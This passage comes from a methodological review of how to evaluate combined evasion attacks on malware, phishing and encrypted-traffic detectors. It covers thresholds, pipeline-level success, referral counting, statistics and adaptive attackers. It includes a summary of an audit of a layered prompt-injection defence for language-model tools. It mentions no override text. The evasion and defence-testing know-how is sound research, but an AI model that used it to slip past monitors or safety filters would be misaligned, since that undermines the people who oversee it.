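| MalConv | With search | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| MalConv | No search | 73.5 | 37.9 |
| MalGraph | With search | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MalGraph | No search | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| SAFE+GNN | With search | 97.4 | 85.0 |

A lower FPR requires a higher detection threshold, so a smaller drop in a file's score is enough to evade detection. The choice of FPR hardly changes the strong attack's success rate on two of the detectors, but the lower FPR nearly doubles the weak attack's success rate on MalConv. Most single edits in a stacking experiment are weak attacks.

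The 100 per cent success rate against MalConv should also be read alongside the number of files MalConv detected before the attack. It detected 3,662 files at 1 per cent FPR but only 559 at 0.1 per cent. If both counts come from the same collection, as the paper's description suggests, MalConv was already missing at least 85 per cent of the files at the stricter setting, so the attack caused only a small loss in TPR, from at most 0.15 to zero.

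The evaluator should set the threshold on benign samples that appear in neither the training data nor the test data, then use the same threshold for every condition. Setting a threshold for a very low FPR requires many such samples. SAFE+GNN's threshold was set on 7,886 benign files, so at an FPR of 0.1 per cent only about eight of them score above it.

### Scores from different models

An attack that works only on samples near the threshold is less alarming than one that also works on samples scored far above it. To distinguish the two, *PhantomCall* repeats its analysis on files that had high scores before the attack. These results are at 1 per cent FPR.

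| Detector | Files detected | Share scoring 0.95 or more | Success on those files | Success on files scoring 0.999 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 3,662 | 16% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| MalGraph | 3,234 | 56% | 91.3% | 81.0% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1,000 | 96% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The attack did not depend on borderline files. MalGraph's most confident detections were harder to overturn, but the attack still overturned four in five of them. The MalConv figure in the last column is based on only 39 files.

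An inconsistency in MalGraph's file counts limits comparisons between the two FPR settings. The group at 0.1 per cent FPR contains 2,431 files that scored 0.95 or more, but the group at 1 per cent contains only 1,806. The higher FPR uses a lower threshold, which cannot remove files already detected with high confidence, so the 1 per cent group cannot simply be the 0.1 per cent group with more files added.

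Confidence drops on different models cannot be compared, because the scale of a score is partly arbitrary. The third column shows that a score of 0.95 is routine for SAFE+GNN but unusual for MalConv. Suppose one model's score is always the square of another's. Both models rank every page in the same order, and at equal FPR they catch the same pages. But an edit that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 on one model, a drop of 0.40, lowers it from 0.81 to 0.25 on the other, a drop of 0.56.

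Calibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, so that 80 per cent of samples scored 0.8 are malicious. This puts models on a common scale, but only for data like the data used to calibrate them. An attacker deliberately makes a page differ from that data, and the scores would also stop matching observed frequencies if phishing became more or less common.

A simpler conversion needs only benign samples. The evaluator replaces each score with the share of benign samples that score at least as high, which stays the same if all the scores are squared. A phishing page that moves from 0.1 to 5 per cent on this scale would no longer be flagged at a threshold set for a 1 per cent FPR.

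### Success against the whole pipeline

When a pipeline has several checks, an attack succeeds end to end only if the sample gets past all of them. Yang and colleagues apply this rule to a malware classifier and a drift detector when they calculate their overall success rate. Their analyst could inspect 500 files, which was 8 per cent of the month's Windows files and 12 per cent of its Android files, so the same limit made a stricter check for Android. Inspection limits are easier to compare when they are reported as a share of traffic.

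Measuring each check separately and multiplying the pass rates can give the wrong number of files that get past both. Suppose 60 of 100 altered files get past the classifier and 50 get past the drift detector. Multiplying the rates gives 30 files that pass both, but the true number could be anything from 10 to 50. It might be 45 if the same well-disguised files tend to get past both checks, or 15 if the changes that get a file past the classifier also make it look unusual, as happened with large perturbations and the CADE detector.

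Multiplying the rates is valid when each one covers only the samples that passed the earlier checks. If 45 of the 60 files that fooled the classifier also pass the drift detector, the second rate is 75 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.75 gives the correct 45 per cent. In *PhantomCall*, the attack hid 85.0 per cent of files from SAFE+GNN at 1 per cent FPR, and 97 per cent of the hidden files that the researchers ran in a test environment still behaved like the original malware. Roughly 82 per cent of detected files therefore became working evasions.

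Correlated errors are common even without an attacker. In the encrypted-traffic study, pairs of models were both wrong on 14 to 17 per cent of flows. Two independent models would each have to be wrong on about 40 per cent of flows to share that many errors, but the best single-view model, with a precision of 0.85 and a TPR of 0.88, was wrong on only about 15 per cent. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found a Q-statistic of 0.983 for their two strongest models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the greatest possible agreement. Multiplying the error rates of such models would greatly underestimate how much gets past both.

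Success against one component can also overstate the threat to a complete product. *PhantomCall* tested four antivirus programs on 5,029 files that had evaded MalConv or MalGraph. Three commercial products missed 14 to 18 per cent of the files, while ClamAV, which relies on known byte patterns, missed 74 per cent. If the products already missed some of the original files, the attack achieved less than these figures suggest.

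### When the answer can be "ask a human"

Many pipelines can refer a doubtful sample to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. TPR and FPR are computed from binary decisions, so an evaluator has to decide whether a referral counts as allowing or blocking the sample. That choice can change the measured rates more than anything the attacker does.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and prompt injection is text meant to override a model's instructions. The study covers 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign texts. In one version of the defence, a local language model reviewed some of the doubtful cases and could change a referral to a block.

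| Version | Allowed | Referred | Blocked | TPR and FPR if a referral counts as detection | TPR and FPR if only a block counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without language model | 1,525 | 3,424 | 51 | 94.8%, 11.7% | 0.8%, 1.5% |
| With language model | 1,525 | 1,932 | 1,543 | 94.8%, 11.7% | 42.3%, 4.7% |

Without the language model, the defence is counted as catching either nearly all attacks or almost none, depending on the convention. Neither pair of rates shows that it sends 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a person. Under the first convention, the versions with and without the language model are indistinguishable, even though the language model moved 1,492 cases out of the human queue.

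Even the low false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent is misleading, because it doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. All 23 benign texts that the simpler version blocked had triggered a filter that was meant for the tool's output but that the pipeline had applied to the input. This filter reacted mostly to words such as "password".

An attack can exploit a badly chosen rule for counting referrals. Suppose a pipeline blocks 60 of 100 phishing pages, refers 30 to reviewers and allows 10. After an attack, it blocks 10, refers 80 and allows 10. If referrals count as detections, the TPR is 0.90 both times and the attack appears to have failed. If only blocks count, the TPR falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The number of pages that actually get through depends on the reviewers. If they catch nine in ten of the pages they see, it rises from 13 to 18. If they also have time for only 40 referrals and the rest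 go through unread, it rises to 54.

Yang and colleagues assume that the analyst recognises every malicious file inspected, which favours the defender. An evaluator without data on reviewers can report the TPR under both conventions, along with the share of traffic referred. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the full distribution of outcomes and the precision of the blocking decision. For an attack, a table of how many samples moved from each outcome to every other is also useful, since a shift from "block" to "refer" may be the attack's main effect.

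### What to report

The primary metric should be the end-to-end TPR at a stated FPR of 1 per cent or less, measured with the same threshold for no attack, each edit alone and both edits together. It shows how much malicious material the defender still catches at a tolerable number of false alarms, and it provides the four rates needed for the predictions for combined edits. Even 1 per cent may be too high for a busy service, since it means 10,000 false alarms for every million benign pages. Results at 0.1 per cent are therefore useful where there are enough benign samples to set the threshold.

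The Android malware competition that *DeepTrust* describes is a precedent. It limited FPR and ranked entries by TPR under attack. In the feature-space track, ties were broken first by TPR under weaker attacks, then by TPR without an attack, and last by FPR. A separate track applied the same FPR limit to attacks on real apps.

The TPR should be reported with the attack success rate among previously detected samples, which excludes samples the detector already missed, and with both flip counts, b and c. The flip counts are also useful when edits are stacked. If the second edit hides 50 pages and exposes 45 others, the TPR barely changes, but an attacker who could choose edits for each page would apply the second edit to the 50 and not to the 45.

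Confidence drops are best used only for diagnosis within a single model, and reported for each sample, not just as an average. They show whether a second edit still lowers scores after the TPR has reached zero, or whether two edits that flip no decisions have brought many pages close to the threshold. A plot of scores before and after each edit, with the threshold marked, would have made the difference between attacks A and B easy to see.

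## How should a test of a combined attack be designed?

Four TPRs measured at one threshold show whether a stack did better than predicted on one set of pages, but not why, or whether it would do so again on other pages. The stack may have had a larger budget, one edit may have erased the other, or the edited pages may no longer work. The evaluator may also have tried many combinations and picked one that did best by chance. Most of these problems are easier to prevent before the first run than to correct afterwards.

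### State the attacker's access first

The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks evaluators to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without that statement, no experiment could contradict a claim that a detector is robust. For a stack, the evaluator should say, for each edit, which part of the pipeline the attacker must write to and what they must know. The evaluator should also say what the attacker sees after submitting a page (a score, a verdict or nothing) and how many pages they may submit.

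The evaluator should fix the threshold, the prediction scale and the main combination at the same time, before seeing the rates. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick a scale that gives the desired answer about whether the perturbations compound.

### Run every part on the same pages

Two edits give four versions of each page, or five if the evaluator applies them in both orders. The order can change the result by several points. Three edits give eight versions, or 16 with every order. Testing the pairs matters because a three-edit stack can beat each edit alone even if one of the three contributes nothing. Each single edit also needs a run at the stack's full budget.

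As a control, the evaluator should run some pages through the editing software with no edit selected, because opening and saving a page may alter it. In the phishing study, edits that apparently did nothing changed one detector's TPR by two points. A second control worth adding is a stack of edits chosen at random. McFadden and colleagues gave every attack in their Android study the same set of code additions, the same access and 20 queries per sample. An attacker who chose additions and query times at random succeeded on 59.4 per cent of samples, compared with 78.8 per cent for their trained attack. Most of the trained attack's success therefore came from the available edits and the queries, not from skill in combining them.

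A test should use the same code for an edit whether it runs alone or in a stack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers under one query budget and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. If a single edit came from the weaker library and the stack from the stronger one, the difference between the libraries could be mistaken for an interaction between edits.

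Commercial detectors are also harder to test because their owners may update them without notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this problem for language models, which researchers must also test as whole systems with several processing steps. An evaluator can reduce the problem by submitting all versions in random order over a short period, then resubmitting some unedited pages to check whether the detector has changed.

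### Check that both edits survive and the object still works

An edit to the page may never reach the features, or another edit may overwrite its effect on them. The evaluator should therefore compare the feature vector the model receives under both edits with the vectors it receives under each edit alone. If the vector under both edits is the same as the vector under edit A alone, edit B did not change the model's input in the combined attack.

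Yuan and colleagues expected the shortened address to override the HTML change, so their first-round attack on both address and HTML features in preprocessing used the same feature values as the address attack alone. They may have been right, but with no second edit, the test could not measure what the HTML change would add.

The main result should include pages where an edit did not survive, because a real attacker would face the same failures. A separate result for pages where both edits survived shows whether a combined attack is weak because the edits conflict or because the model is robust to them.

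The evaluator must check that the object still works after all the edits are applied, since two edits that are harmless alone can break it together. An object that evades detection but no longer works counts as a failed attack. For malware, *Tarallo* (2025) describes running the original and modified programs five times each in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. Repeated runs help because even an unedited program may behave differently each time. For a phishing page, the evaluator can check on an isolated server that the page looks right and its form still submits test data.

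### How many samples does an interaction need?

Suppose the TPR is 0.95 with no edits, 0.80 under edit A, 0.70 under edit B and 0.50 under both. The additive prediction is 0.55, so the stack lowered detection by 0.05 more than predicted. If the evaluator used n different pages for each condition, the standard error of that excess is

√{[p0(1 − p0) + pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) + pAB(1 − pAB)] / n}.

With 500 pages per condition, the standard error of the interaction is √(0.6675 / 500), or about 0.037. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no interaction. The same data show clearly that the stack beat edit B, by 0.20 with a standard error of 0.03. An interaction is harder to establish because it combines the errors of four rates and is often smaller than the effects of the edits.

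Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, the required number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6675 / 0.05²,

which is about 2,100 pages per condition, or 8,400 in total.

### Pairing the samples

Testing all four versions of the same pages usually takes far fewer. Count a detected page as 1 and a missed page as 0, and calculate for each page

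d = (result under A) + (result under B) − (result with no edits) − (result under both).

The average of d is the excess over the additive prediction. If no edit ever makes the detector catch a page that it would otherwise miss, d is +1 for a page that evades only under both edits, −1 for a page that either edit alone would hide, and 0 for every other page. Pages that always evade or never evade add no noise to the estimate, but they would make the four rates vary if each rate came from a separate sample.

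The four TPRs above could arise if 10 per cent of pages needed both edits to evade detection and either edit alone was enough for another 5 per cent. With 500 pages, the standard error would be 0.017 and the interval about 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero. About 460 pages, each in four versions, would give 80 per cent power. Pairing saves fewer pages if either edit alone is enough for a larger share of them, and it can lose its advantage if the edits often undo each other's effects.

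McNemar's test uses the same pairing to ask whether the stack beats its best single layer. Let b be the number of pages that only the stack hides, and c the number that only the single edit hides. Pages with the same verdict under both attacks don't count. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If b = 30 and c = 14, the statistic is 5.8 and p is about 0.02. If b = 80 and c = 64, the stack again hides 16 more pages, but the statistic is 1.8 and p is about 0.18. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test is safer.

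McNemar's test says nothing about the interaction, because it compares only two conditions. For the interaction, the evaluator can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many pages as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all four verdicts for each page drawn.
2. Recalculate the four TPRs and the gap between the observed and predicted rates.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the gaps.

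This works for both the additive and independence predictions. The log-odds prediction needs more care because it is undefined if a resampled TPR is exactly zero or one.

### Repetitions are not new samples

Both calculations assume that the pages are independent. Yuan and colleagues call their assessment of the 12 first-round attacks statistically validated because they trained 50 versions of each detector. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether a simple change to the address and links lowered the TPR on Zenodo. For the detectors with all features, p was 0.221 for the random forest and 0.002 for the neural network, so they concluded that the attack affected the neural network but not the random forest.

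Like the standard deviations in their tables, these p-values reflect differences between retrained models, not between samples of phishing pages. The retrained models are not independent either, since two random 80 per cent samples of the same collection share most of their pages. The neural network's TPR fell from 0.97 to 0.94, a drop of three of the 100 attacked pages. If a single model missed three pages it had detected before the attack and detected no new ones, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.25. Training 5,000 models instead of 50 would probably push the Welch p-value close to zero, even with the same 100 pages.

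The test found no significant difference for the random forest (p = 0.221), but that does not show that the model is "immune", as the study's abstract calls it. Only a confidence interval would show how large a drop remains possible. A bootstrap that resamples both pages and trained models would account for the uncertainty from each. The discussion of the 66 multi-space pairs includes no significance tests.

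Repeated splits also risk leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training. If the evaluator chooses the attacked pages once and draws a new 80:20 split for each model, each attacked page will be in about four of every five training sets unless the evaluator holds it out.

### Related samples and leaks

Network flows from one infection resemble each other, as do phishing pages built from one kit. If 500 pages come from 50 kits, ten from each, and the correlation between results within a kit is 0.5, the 500 pages provide only as much information as about 91 independent pages (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

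In their study of encrypted traffic, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues counted 17,577 flows but only 2,132 groups of flows that shared a source, destination, port and recording. They kept each of the 62 recordings entirely in training or entirely in testing, and for the forged traffic they bootstrapped over whole recordings instead of flows. This matters because a single recording can make up much of a test fold. One supplied 1,626 flows, 45 per cent of its fold, and none was labelled malicious. Precision in that fold was 0.479, compared with at least 0.859 in the other four.

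They also saw that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results, could never reach significance when comparing detectors on unaltered traffic across five folds. Even if one detector wins in all five, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625. They therefore reported those comparisons only descriptively. A sixth fold would lower the minimum to 0.031, but it would add no recordings.

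The detectors replaced each server fingerprint with its frequency. In their most useful experiment, the researchers deliberately made the mistake of calculating those frequencies from the whole dataset, including the test flows. This raised the F1 of the handshake view by 0.28, more than ten times the gain from combining the two views. Some fingerprints occur almost only in malicious flows, so their frequencies revealed the labels. In a stacking test, a leak like this could raise the TPR measured without an attack and exaggerate the damage from any edit that changes the leaked feature. Fitting every preprocessing step on the training data alone prevents this.

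The age of the samples can also distort a test. The attack by McFadden and colleagues succeeded on 70.0 per cent of malware from the detectors' training period and on 95.4 per cent of malware from three years later. A test should therefore run all versions of a sample against detectors trained on data from the same period.

An evaluator who tests only samples that every detector caught before the attack can check whether this restriction affects the result. Allagan and colleagues used 300 such phishing sites, then repeated the calculation on all the sites each detector had caught. The median evasion cost stayed the same.

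### Choosing among many combinations

Suppose an evaluator tests 66 pairs at the 5 per cent level and none of them interacts. The expected number of false positives is 3.3, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97 per cent. The phishing study's 66 pairs share edits and pages, so they are not independent and the chance is different.

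The size of the best result is also misleading. If every true excess is zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.037, the largest of 66 independent estimates would average almost 0.09. Someone who reported only this pair would describe a nine-point interaction that does not exist.

The evaluator can require stronger evidence for each pair by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests and gives about 0.0008 here. Keeping the same power at that level takes more than twice as many pages. A method that needs fewer pages is to choose the best stack on one set of pages and test it once on another. With 1,000 pages, the evaluator might use 500 to choose the edits, their strengths and their order, then test that stack unchanged on the other 500. All pages from one kit must go in the same set.

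The best single layer also needs to be chosen on pages outside the final test set. The lowest of several measured TPRs is probably a little lower than its true value, so choosing the baseline on the final test pages tends to make the stack's gain look too small. A claim about detectors in general needs further testing on detectors that were not used in the choice.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

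An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls tests against attackers unaware of the defence a bare minimum with very little value. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later fell to adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

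More recent work gives the same advice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts fixed attacks as a baseline, but warns that a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and in response runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, on 1,024 examples. A standard set makes results comparable, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

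McFadden and colleagues measured how much a test with a fixed attack can understate the risk of evasion. They altered malware to evade a substitute detector, then submitted it unchanged to the real target, where 43.3 per cent evaded detection. When the same trained attacker could respond to the target's verdicts, the success rate rose to 78.8 per cent. The adaptive attack overtook the fixed one within three queries on average.

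A test that gives the attacker unrealistic access overstates what a real attacker can do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a compelling test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. The phisher whom Yuan and colleagues consider realistic has none of this access. The 2019 guide tells evaluators to assume that the defence is public, but also says that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test. For a phishing detector, it makes sense to report separate results for a fixed stack without feedback, an adaptive attack with a few verdicts, and an attack with full knowledge.

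Adaptation can also create a false interaction. If the evaluator tunes the stack to the detector but not the single edits, the measured gain combines the effects of stacking and tuning. Each single edit needs its own search, with the same number of attempts as the stack. To test whether a search was long enough, the 2019 guide suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not rise. The adaptive attacker should also face every check in the pipeline at once, including any drift detector of the kind Yang and colleagues tested.

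### What to report

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Access | Write access and knowledge needed for each edit; feedback and number of queries |
| Conditions | TPR for no edits, each edit, each sub-combination and each order, at one threshold and a stated FPR |
| Budget | Cost of every condition, and the best single layer at the stack's budget |
| Validity | Share of stacked samples in which every edit survives, and share that still work |
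| Data | Number of samples and independent groups; how the evaluator chose them and kept them out of training |
| Gain over best layer | Both paired counts, b and c, with McNemar's test |
| Interaction | Gap between observed and predicted TPR on each scale, with a 95% interval |
| Selection | Number of combinations tried, and the chosen stack's result on new samples |
| Adaptation | Results for fixed and adaptive attackers, with equal tuning for the stack and its parts |
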